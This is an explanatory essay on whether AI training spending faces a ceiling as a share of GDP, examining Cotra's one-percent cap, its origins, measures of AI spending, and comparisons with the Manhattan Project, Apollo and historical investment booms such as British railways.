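# Is there a ceiling on AI training spending as a share of GDP?

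## What does it mean to say that AI spending has a ceiling as a share of GDP?

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), a spending ceiling is a share of GDP above which the forecaster assumes AI spending will not rise. Developers make AI models through training runs, very large computations in which a program adjusts its internal settings until it predicts its data well. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, and they cost more. If training runs kept growing at their recent rate, a single run would eventually cost more than the whole economy produces, so a long-range forecast needs some rule for where the growth stops.

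The best-known rule comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report on when developers could afford to train "transformative AI" (AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did). Cotra assumed that a single training run would never cost more than about one percent of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the largest national economy. Whether such a rule is plausible depends on which spending it covers, which economy it refers to, and what would stop spending from going higher.

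### Output and the training budget

GDP is a flow, the market value of the goods and services that labour and property in a country produce over a period, usually a year. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts US GDP at $30.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2025. This is an annual rate, which expresses a quarter's activity as if it continued for a year, according to BEA (2026), the US statistical agency for GDP. Actual output in the quarter was about $7.6 trillion. Quarterly spending on AI also has to be converted to an annual rate before it is divided by this figure, so a company that spends $10 billion in a quarter is spending at a rate of $40 billion a year.

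The link between money and training is an identity, true by definition:

training computation (FLOP) = spending (dollars) × price-performance (FLOP per dollar)

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOPs, $100 million buys 10²⁶. If computation grows fivefold in a year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOPs as before, the budget must have grown to 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3, times its earlier size.

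Those are close to the real numbers. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation in frontier training runs has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. It estimates that training costs have grown 3.5 times a year. This is slightly more than dividing the first rate by the second gives, but the rates cover different years, so a small difference is unsurprising. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and more detailed study, estimated slower cost growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

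No national economy grows nearly this fast. US GDP in current dollars rose at an annual rate of 8.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and most of that was inflation, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Even with GDP growing 8 percent a year, a budget that grows 3.5-fold a year more than triples its share of GDP every year. If the share starts out tiny, this can go on for some time. Once the share stops rising, computation can grow only as fast as GDP growth and chip improvements together allow. With GDP growing 5 percent a year and chips improving at Epoch AI's rate, computation would grow a little under 1.6-fold a year. Better algorithms are not part of the identity. They let a developer get more out of a given amount of computation, and a spending ceiling does not directly limit them.

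### Four sums of money

"AI spending" can mean at least four different sums, and they differ by factors of ten to a thousand.

The smallest measure is the amortised cost of one final training run. The developer still has the chips when the run ends, so for hardware this measure counts only the value they lose during the run. Cottier and colleagues start with the chips' purchase price, reduce it for any time since the chips became available, and then depreciate the chips for each hour of use at a rate that leaves them with about 72 percent of their value after a year. They add the cost of energy. By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train. The most expensive run since then cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg that uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. Epoch's database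 has cost estimates for only some models, so the true maximum may be higher.

The cost of the final training run excludes experiments, smaller models and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run alone. Including this extra computation brought their estimate of GPT-4's amortised hardware cost to about $90 million. Staff costs are additional, and made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost of the four models they examined.

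A developer's yearly spending on all computing is far larger still, because it covers every model in development as well as answering users. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

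Another measure is the purchase price of a cluster, the collection of chips on one site that can carry out a large run. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortised cost of the run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading cluster in March 2025, Elon Musk's xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and a hardware cost of about $7 billion, excluding the building and any power plant. It also found that the price of leading clusters grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, more slowly than the cost of runs. One reason is that the length of runs has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so each run uses up more of the life of its machines.

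The largest sum is the whole industry's yearly capital expenditure (capex), which covers everything companies spend on chips, data centres and power equipment for AI. Much of it has little to do with training frontier models. It also pays for cloud services and for the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding the developers' own spending to capex would count some chips twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their machines from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Their rent helps pay for hardware already included in the hyperscalers' capex.

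### A worked example

Suppose a developer buys a cluster for $50 billion, a realistic price for a site that draws one gigawatt of power, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Epoch AI estimates that a site of this size costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Suppose also that the cluster lasts four years, loses value evenly, and spends 100 days on one training run.

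Spread evenly over four years of use, the cluster's $50 billion cost is $12.5 billion a year, so a 100-day training run costs about $3.4 billion. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so the cluster costs 0.16 percent of GDP and the run costs 0.011 percent.

The four-year life is a simplification. With the faster depreciation that Cottier and colleagues use, a run that starts as soon as the chips arrive would cost about $4.4 billion, and running costs at Epoch AI's rate would add about $0.3 billion. Both corrections are small compared with the almost 15-fold difference in cost between the run and the cluster.

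The same factor applies to any ceiling. One percent of US GDP is about $310 billion. If the ceiling applies to the price of the cluster, a 100-day run can have an amortised cost of at most about $21 billion. If it applies to the amortised cost of the run, the developer can use a cluster worth up to $4.5 trillion, or nearly 15 percent of a year's US output. Two forecasters who both set the ceiling at one percent of GDP could therefore disagree by more than a factor of ten about how much computation it allows.

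### Which output, and over what period?

The choice of denominator matters less than the choice of numerator, but it can still change the conclusion. The main alternative to US GDP is gross world product (GWP), the combined output of all countries. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts it at $118 trillion for 2025 at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, it was $210 trillion.

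| | Cost | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP, market rates | Share of GWP, purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the cluster | $50 billion | 0.16% | 0.042% | 0.024% |
| One year of its use | $12.5 billion | 0.040% | 0.011% | 0.0059% |
| One 100-day run | $3.4 billion | 0.011% | 0.0029% | 0.0016% |

The same machine thus yields shares that differ by a factor of about a hundred.

US GDP is the natural measure for a project that the US government would fund through taxes. For companies that sell, borrow and buy chips worldwide, gross world product (GWP) seems the better choice. It should be measured at market exchange rates, because chips trade internationally and are no cheaper for buyers in poorer countries. Epoch AI points out that the industry's capex in 2026, at close to $1 trillion a year, was almost 1 percent of GWP and 3 percent of US GDP. That spending would fall just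 under a 1 percent ceiling on total capex if the ceiling were set as a share of GWP, but far exceed it if it were set as a share of US GDP.

Worldwide capex divided by US GDP is also a ratio rather than a true share, because some of the data centres are in other countries. Even in US data centres, many of the chips are imported, and BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists imports as a subtraction in the calculation of GDP. Buying an imported server adds the same amount to investment and imports, so it doesn't change GDP. US spending alone has to be estimated from its components. Epoch AI adds construction spending on US data centres, an estimate for networking equipment, and US companies' spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. This total still includes some ordinary office computing.

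The period over which spending is counted can also mislead. GDP is measured per year, while a training run may last 100 days and a construction programme several years. Pilz and colleagues mention the $500 billion commitment to Project Stargate, a plan for AI data centres. That is 1.6 percent of one year's US GDP, or 0.4 percent a year if the spending is spread evenly over four years. Both figures are correct, but a comparison with an earlier national project has to use the same measure for both, either total cost or spending in the most expensive year.

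### What would stop the spending?

"Ceiling" can also stand for several different claims about the world, and the evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

A ceiling on AI spending may mean that nobody has ever devoted more than a certain share of output to a single project of this type. Economic history can settle whether that is true, provided past projects and AI are measured the same way. But the historical record alone cannot show why earlier spenders stopped where they did. They may have run out of money or gotten what they wanted.

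A forecaster may instead mean that nobody could raise more money. The evidence for this kind of ceiling comes from company accounts and from how much investors and lenders are willing to provide. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the capex of five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year, after which further growth would depend on savings or outside money. Observers disagree about how near the limit is. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in building AI data centres, while Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. However, Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and investors might be less willing to fund a company that grew more slowly.

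A third claim is that spending more would be unprofitable. Cottier and colleagues observe that whether a billion-dollar run is justified depends on how profitable the resulting model is. The test is the return on the next billion dollars, which can be poor even when past spending has been very profitable. This limit depends on how valuable AI turns out to be. Developers would stop well below one percent of GDP if AI turned out to be worth little, but spending much more could be worthwhile if it sharply raised economic growth, which would also make GDP larger.

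Finally, the claim may mean that, past some point, physical limits prevent developers from turning money into working machines fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if trends continue, the leading cluster of June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses. They expect power to limit growth before money or chips do. None of these quantities has any particular tie to GDP.

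A physical limit need not limit spending, either, because buyers bid up the price of chips when supply is short. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 as supply tightened. In the identity, spending rises while the computation per dollar falls, so their product may hardly change. A forecaster who expects shortages of power or chips therefore has reason to cap computation in FLOP rather than spending in dollars.

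## Where does the one-percent figure come from?

The figure is older than Cotra's report. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every 3.5 months. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) worked out how long anyone could afford to continue this growth. The price of computation was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The largest experiment so far was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Carey estimated that its computing had cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run.

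The trend would have to end once an experiment cost more than the richest buyer could pay. Carey took this buyer to be the US government, which had spent 1 percent of annual GDP on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5 percent on NASA during the Apollo programme. Carey supposed that the government could spend at most 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion, on one AI experiment, and that a private company could spend at most $20 billion, about as much as Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year.

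Carey called these figures upper bounds, since the trend could end sooner if AI research turned out to be less useful than expected. They also didn't need to be precise, because costs were rising so fast that lowering the government's limit from 1 percent to 0.3 percent of GDP would end the trend only seven to nine months earlier. Cotra's forecast, which runs to 2100, depends more on the level of the cap, because spending stays at the cap for decades after reaching it.

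### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Cotra needed to estimate, for each year, the most that any actor would pay for the computing in a single training run. Rose Hadshar's post *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the passages that explain how Cotra made this estimate. It compares Cotra's inputs with those of forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

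The path starts with a $1 billion run in 2025. In 2020 Cotra guessed that the largest run for an unreleased or proprietary model had cost $2 million to $8 million. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 would require spending to double about every six months. She considered that consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. She thought several companies would pay a few hundred million dollars for a run even if it produced only promising research. After technology shares fell in 2022, she became less confident that a billion-dollar run would happen by 2025. The most expensive run with a public cost estimate has had an amortised cost of only hundreds of millions of dollars.

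Cotra then estimated how much a company could pay by 2040 if it had already completed billion-dollar runs and had a chance to train transformative AI. The estimate combined four considerations:

1. Cash. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. A small number of executives could commit tens of billions to a sufficiently lucrative project.
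2. Borrowing. The market value of large technology companies was about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. A company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for such a project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion.
3. Growth. If AI kept improving, these companies would make up a larger share of the economy and could raise more money. By about 2040, one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project.
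4. The final run's share of the budget. Cotra's intuition was that the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for its final run. This left about $100 billion for that run.

Cash of $50 billion to $100 billion plus the borrowing comes to between $150 billion and $600 billion. Dividing by 2 to 10 leaves $15 billion to $300 billion for the final run, not counting any growth in the companies. The $100 billion estimate is reasonable within that range, but the inputs would also support a figure several times smaller.

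Spending has to double every 2.3 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years. Cotra rounded this to about two years, which, if taken literally, would lead to a training run of about $180 billion in 2040. Hadshar lists Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years, which would lead to a $64 billion run.

Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, tested whether spending $100 billion on one AI model was plausible by comparing it with the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.5 percent of US GDP at its height. A similar effort in 2022 would have cost about $100 billion. If US GDP grew 3 percent a year from about $21 trillion in 2020, it would reach $38 trillion in 2040, and a $100 billion training run would cost 0.26 percent of it. Cotra's reasoning about what companies can afford therefore supports spending only up to about a quarter of the one-percent threshold, and the case for the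 rest comes from government projects.

### The cap itself

Cotra expected spending on computation eventually to grow no faster than the GDP of the largest national economy. She assumed that this economy would grow 3 percent a year, close to the US average over the previous few decades. In her model the doubling time lengthens as spending approaches the cap. In 2020 dollars, the cap is roughly

cap in year *t* = 0.01 × $21 trillion × 1.03^(*t* − 2020)

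This gives a cap of $210 billion in 2020, $380 billion in 2040 and $2.2 trillion in 2100. Once a developer reaches the cap, its spending doubles about every 23 years instead of every two.

Cotra set the cap at about 1 percent of GDP with two "technological megaprojects" in mind. She put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and that of Apollo at about 3.6 percent, spread over its four most expensive years. Later forecasters have used the same threshold. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, for example, estimates when a training run will cost more than $233 billion, which was about 1 percent of US GDP in 2021.

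Cotra's figures come to 0.34 percent of GDP a year for the Manhattan Project and 0.9 percent a year for Apollo. One percent is more than either project's yearly share but less than either project's total. It is therefore a generous reading of history if a training run should count against one year's output, but a cautious one if it should count against the output of the several years a developer spends preparing for it.

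### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

Other writers give different shares for the same two projects. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), written for the US Congress, compares the projects using spending in each one's most expensive year. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, also uses peak spending.

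| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | 1% (three-year cost, divided by GDP in 1945) | 0.5% (all of NASA in 1966) |
| Cotra | 1.7% over five years, or 0.34% a year | 3.6% over four years, or 0.9% a year |
| Stine | 0.4% in the peak year | 0.4% in the peak year (Apollo only) |
| Berg and Ho | 0.4% at the peak | 0.8% at the peak (all of NASA) |

The estimates differ partly because they measure cost over different periods. Carey describes 1 percent as a share of annual GDP, but the passage he quotes in support, from a 2017 study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, divides the project's three-year cost of $2 billion by the GDP of 1945 alone. Spread over the three years, the cost is about 0.3 percent of GDP a year, which is close to Cotra's average and a little below the peak-year share.

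Another part is which spending counts as Apollo's, since NASA also did other work in the 1960s. Of NASA's $4.5 billion in funding in the 1966 fiscal year, $3.0 billion went to Apollo, according to Stine. US GDP in 1966 was $815 billion by Carey's figures, so NASA's funding was 0.55 percent of GDP and Apollo's was 0.37 percent.

Neither explanation accounts for Cotra's totals, which look too high. Stine puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost* lists US GDP for those years, including $228 billion for 1945. The whole project cost just under 1 percent of 1945 GDP, or about 0.2 percent a year on average. A total of 1.7 percent would require a GDP of about $129 billion, which is lower than in any year of the project.

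The gap is larger for Apollo. Four years at the peak rate of $3.0 billion would come to $12 billion, or 1.5 percent of 1966 GDP. Counting all of NASA, at $4.5 billion a year, raises this to 2.2 percent. Even Stine's totals for Apollo over its whole life, $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion, are only 2.4 and 3.1 percent of 1966 GDP. Berg and Ho's peak of 0.8 percent also implies annual spending of about $6.5 billion, well above NASA's $4.5 billion. They probably used a broader measure of NASA's budget.

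Stine puts the Manhattan Project's peak in 1946, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts it in 1944. This makes little difference to the denominator, because GDP was almost the same in both years.

On the better-documented numbers, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of GDP in their most expensive year, equivalent to a little over $120 billion at the US GDP of 2025. A one-percent limit on yearly spending would be more than twice that. As a limit on a project's total cost, one percent almost exactly matches the Manhattan Project and is well below Apollo.

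### A project is larger than a training run

The historical figures also cover entire programmes, while Cotra's cap applies only to the computing for one final run. She estimates that a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, so a project whose final run reached the cap would cost 2 to 10 percent of GDP. Her totals for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, 1.7 and 3.6 percent, overlap only with the bottom of this range. If the 1 percent cap applied to the whole project instead, the final run could cost only 0.1 to 0.5 percent of GDP.

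Most of the Manhattan Project's budget also went on things that outlasted it. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, broke down the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945. About 80 percent went to the sites that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them. Nearly three-quarters of the total was for "plant" rather than "operations", and Wellerstein takes "plant" to mean construction and other one-off costs. The project was mainly an industrial building programme, so its closest equivalent in AI is data centre construction.

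Brookings divides the Manhattan Project's cost by the four bombs it had produced by August 1945 and gets $5 billion per bomb in 1996 dollars. This is a fair average for those four bombs, but it includes the cost of factories that could go on producing material for more bombs.

Charging a whole cluster to one training run would have the same problem, and Cotra's model avoids it by counting only the time the run uses. In 2022 Cotra explained that the original forecast had used the rental price of an Nvidia V100 chip, about $1 an hour. But counting only the run's time makes the cap much looser than the historical spending it is based on. A 100-day run at the cap needs a cluster worth nearly 15 percent of GDP, and neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo suggests that a government would build one.

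### One country's output or the world's

Cotra released the report as a draft in 2020. In the discussion beneath the post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, a commenter thought it odd to set the limit by the largest country's GDP, since the money might well come from multinational companies that depended more on the world economy than on any one country. Using world output would raise the cap by an estimated two to three doublings, which would allow another four to six years of rapid growth at a doubling every two years. That estimate is close to 2025 figures, which put gross world product at 3.8 times US GDP at market exchange rates (1.9 doublings) and 6.8 times at purchasing power parity (2.8 doublings).

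The commenter was less sure about the percentage. The world economy might split into blocs, with Alphabet dominant everywhere except China, but even then the cap would rise about fourfold. A company does not have to pay for welfare or an army, so it could put a larger share of its resources into one project than a government could, but it has far fewer resources than the whole economy. The commenter guessed that these effects roughly cancelled out, leaving about 1 percent of total output for megaprojects.

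Cotra replied that she had considered using gross world product, but each time she had wanted to lower the percentage to compensate, because coordination would probably be weaker across the whole world than within something the size of a nation. She used GDP because there were "more reference points for it".

This is a sensible reason for choosing a unit, but it makes the 1 percent meaningful only for the economy it refers to. One percent of US GDP is about 0.26 percent of world output at 2025 exchange rates. Applying the 1 percent to world output instead would nearly quadruple the cap, and the Manhattan Project is not evidence for the larger figure.

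In the same exchange, Cotra suggested a way to estimate spending without the historical analogy. A forecaster could estimate the value a transformative model would create for the world, the share its developer would capture as profit, and the future size of the leading company, then work out how much a rational company would invest. The commenter doubted that the spending would be rational, pointing out that much of the wealth Microsoft created had gone to global development through one of its owners, although this did nothing for Microsoft's profits. Someone might fund transformative AI in the same spirit. Cotra agreed that spending could differ from the rational amount but thought it more likely to fall short, because transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it and companies might be unable to raise enough capital to take full advantage.

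### A maximum or a forecast?

Cotra described the cap as the maximum that spending could reach, but in the model spending reaches the cap and stays there, so the cap is also a forecast. Rose Hadshar objected to this in a post written in a personal capacity. Hadshar argued that a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo is possible, but that governments may not get involved, and a company could spend 1 percent of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated. Hadshar agreed that spending was unlikely to exceed the cap, but thought that a median guess, the level that spending is equally likely to end up above or below, should be lower. Hadshar also treated the incentive Cotra had assumed, a clear prospect of training a transformative model, as an upper bound.

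The choice of examples supports the objection. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous partly because they were so large. Stine compared them with the federal energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s, which peaked at only 0.1 percent of GDP. Using that programme as the anchor would have set the cap at a tenth of Cotra's level. Stine also points out that the government was the customer for both the bomb and the moon landing, whereas energy technology had to succeed in the market. Most AI developers also depend on the market, because they need customers or investors to cover their costs.

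But the history is also weak evidence that spending could not have gone higher. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, and the final cost was 15 times as much. Congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a "blank check" in 1944, while knowing almost nothing about the work, according to Stine. The project ended after Japan surrendered, and there is no sign that it had reached the limit of what the country could pay. The B-29 bomber cost more than the atomic bomb, about $3 billion against about $2 billion, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

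Forecasters in the tournament challenged the cap as both too high and too low. Some argued that AI might become modular, so that each experiment stayed small even as total spending on training grew. Others noted that few developers would want a run to last more than a few months, which limits how much one run can cost. Hadshar also reports the opposite argument, that if AI caused explosive economic growth, developers could devote almost unlimited resources to it. In that case a cap on the share of GDP might still hold, but GDP would grow faster than the 3 percent Cotra assumed, so the cap in dollars would be far too low.

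In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that many inputs were not well pinned down. Even so, the model uses a single value for the cap, with no range. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn argued that using single values for other important inputs, such as the rate at which computation gets cheaper, makes the model's results look more certain than they are, and the same criticism applies to the cap.

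Cotra's spending path has been fairly accurate so far. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Alexander, compares her assumptions with what happened between 2020 and 2025. Alexander judges that she was "pretty close" on the growth of spending, and that her large error was in how fast algorithms would improve. This is good evidence for the early part of the path, which she based on company budgets, but it doesn't test the cap, because 1 percent of US GDP is hundreds of times the cost of even the most expensive known run.

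### What Apollo-sized spending would buy

By 2025 some people in Washington were proposing a Manhattan Project for AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had made this its top recommendation in November 2024. Berg and Ho calculated how large a training run such a project could carry out. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's AI chips, and invest a share of GDP similar to what the Manhattan Project or Apollo received at its peak.

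At their Apollo share of 0.8 percent, the budget would be $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho assumed that this would continue for three years, that 80 percent would go on hardware, and that each dollar would buy 1.3 times as much computing power every year. The chips would then be equivalent to about $780 billion of hardware at the first year's price-performance:

$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $780 billion

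Each of those dollars buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, or twice that if the chips use less precise 8-bit numbers. Running the chips at 40 percent of their maximum speed for 100 days would total 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 6,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Their headline estimate, which also accounts for power supply, is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027.

Berg and Ho did not predict that the project would happen, and they left out some serious difficulties. A sudden increase in demand would raise the price of chips, and a war over Taiwan could cut off much of the supply. Developers also need time for smaller trial runs before attempting a training run several thousand times larger than GPT-4's.

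Cotra's one-percent cap is far above what a training run would cost under a budget the size of Apollo's, one of the projects behind the cap. Three years of Apollo-sized budgets would total $732 billion. If the machines lost their value evenly over four years, a 100-day run that used all of them would cost about $50 billion, or 0.16 percent of GDP. A run costing one percent of GDP would require the government to spend about six times as much over those three years.

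Berg and Ho also found that US spending on AI hardware was already heading towards the scale of Apollo without a national project. They extended the trend in Nvidia's sales of AI hardware to US companies and got about $230 billion a year, nearly the same as their Apollo budget. The resulting stock of chips would be equivalent to about 27 million of Nvidia's H100s and could carry out a 100-day run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP if one organisation controlled all of it, which no company did. They estimated that pooling the chips would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have, and bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year.

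## Do earlier investment booms and wartime efforts show a limit?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP in their most expensive year, but British investors put 7.3 percent of their country's GDP into railways in 1847, and the US government spent roughly a third of national output on the Second World War in 1944. If there is a one percent limit, it must apply to a narrower category of spending than railway booms or wars.

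### What earlier booms and wars cost

The most detailed figures are for Britain during the Railway Mania of the 1840s, when the public rushed to buy shares in new railway companies. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) lists GDP and railway investment for every year from 1830 to 1860, using modern reconstructions because nobody measured GDP at the time. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, about 7% of that year's GDP of £604 million. Railways then accounted for half of all investment in the country and received more than twice what the government spent on the military.

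*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, compares the projected construction of AI data centres in the US with five earlier US booms. Construction would average 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than any of the five. Railroads come closest, at 2.24 percent, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh discussed the other averages in a Brookings podcast interview, *The $10 trillion question* (2026), and 许 published a Chinese transcript of it in *史上最大投资潮*. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft used somewhat different averages.

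Two other sources cover the most expensive years. Fortune (2026) puts US railroad spending in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of GDP. The technology investor Tomasz Tunguz compared AI with the peak years of eight earlier US undertakings. Where the table gives two averages for a boom, the second is from the March draft.

| | Average per year | Highest year | What the figures count | Source |
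|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1841–50 | 3.4% | 7.3% (1847) | All railway investment, nearly all of it private | Odlyzko |
| US canals | 0.66% | – | Canal construction | Van Nieuwerburgh's interview |
| US railroads | 2.24% (1870–90) or 2.4% (1865–90) | Nearly 5% (early 1870s) or 6.0% (1870) | Railroad investment; the 2.24% leaves out locomotives and rolling stock | EconoTimes; Van Nieuwerburgh; Fortune; Tunguz |
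| US electrification | 0.5% or 1.1% (1905–25) | – | Investment in electrification | Van Nieuwerburgh's interview; Van Nieuwerburgh |
| US interstate highways | 1.1% (1950s) or 1.6% (1956–73) | 2.0% (1964) | Highway construction, probably including many other roads | Van Nieuwerburgh's interview; Van Nieuwerburgh; Tunguz |
| US telecommunications | 1.10% or 0.8% (both 1996–2003) | 1.2% (2000) | Telecoms and fibre-optic networks | EconoTimes; Van Nieuwerburgh; Tunguz |
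| US military, Second World War | – | 37.8% (1944) | All defence spending, including pay and supplies | Tunguz |

Most of these numbers are rough. Van Nieuwerburgh warned in the interview that the historical estimates do not all use the same basis. The average for telecommunications rose by more than a third between the two drafts even though it covered the same years, so the difference must come from what the estimates count.

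The highway figures seem to cover much more than the Interstate Highway System. Odlyzko puts the cost of that system at $129 billion over 35 years, or $3.7 billion a year, which was about 0.45 percent of US GDP in 1966. Spending 1.6 percent of that year's GDP annually would have paid for the whole system in about ten years. Spending on the Interstate system alone was probably well below one percent of GDP a year.

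Tunguz's figure for the Second World War is hard to reproduce. The accompanying dollar amounts, $63 billion of defence spending and a GDP of $175 billion, give 36 percent. That GDP also looks low, since US GDP was $228 billion in 1945, which would make the share only 28 percent. Tunguz may have taken the percentage and the dollar amounts from different sources. Even 28 percent is almost four times the peak of British railway investment.

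The comparison between railroads and AI also depends on what equipment each figure includes. Van Nieuwerburgh said the railroad average might be a little low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI projection includes chips, and computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. Buildings and power equipment alone would be about 1.2 percent of GDP a year, roughly half the railroad average. An estimate of AI spending without chips would not be much use, but the AI projection exceeds the railroad average only because it includes computing equipment.

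Shares of GDP are a better guide than sums adjusted for inflation. Henderson (2026), in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*, puts the cost of the railroads at about $173 billion in today's dollars, against a projected $10 trillion for data centres, about 60 times as much. As an average share of GDP, the data centre figure is only 1.6 times as large, because the 19th-century economy was so much smaller.

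### Aschenbrenner's comparisons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used some of the same history in 2024 to argue that AI spending could go much higher. In "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", section IIIa of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that total AI investment could exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 percent of US GDP. He argued that this would be among the largest investment programmes ever, but not unprecedented.

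The most striking comparison is with British railways. Aschenbrenner wrote that private investment in them from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40 percent of British GDP, and that the same share of US GDP would be about $11 trillion. Odlyzko's table gives a total of £180 million, or 34 percent of an average year's GDP in that decade. Dividing by GDP in 1842 or 1843, the lowest of the decade, gives 39 percent. Aschenbrenner's figure is therefore a little high, but not by enough to affect the argument. In a study of a later boom, Odlyzko put the railway manias of the 1840s and the 1860s at 15 to 20 percent of GDP each. The 1840s estimate matches investment in the three peak years, 1846 to 1848, which totaled 18 percent.

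These percentages are multi-year totals divided by a single year's output. A total of 34 percent over ten years averages 3.4 percent a year, close to the Brookings projection for AI. The projected boom would thus be larger than any in US history, but about as large as one Britain has already had.

Aschenbrenner's figure for telecommunications is also about right. He put investment from 1996 to 2001 at nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars, or about $167 billion a year. Tunguz equates $226 billion in 2025 dollars with 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000, which implies a GDP of about $19 trillion in those dollars. Aschenbrenner's figure is therefore 0.9 percent of GDP a year, between Van Nieuwerburgh's two averages.

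China is a weaker comparison. It has invested more than 40 percent of its GDP for two decades, but this covers housing, roads, factories and everything else it builds. A single technology can take only part of the total. In Britain in 1847, total investment was 14.6 percent of GDP, and railways took half of it. China's record suggests that a country can invest far more than Britain did if it consumes less of what it produces, but it doesn't show how much of that investment could go to AI.

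Aschenbrenner also pointed to wartime borrowing. Britain, France and Germany each borrowed more than 100 percent of GDP in the First World War, and the US borrowed more than 60 percent in the Second. These are again totals over several years, and they fit what Odlyzko reports about earlier wars. In 1814, the year before Waterloo, the British government spent £107 million, a third of it borrowed, when GDP was about £300 million. By the 1840s Britain's national debt was about 160 percent of GDP, built up over more than a century of wars with France.

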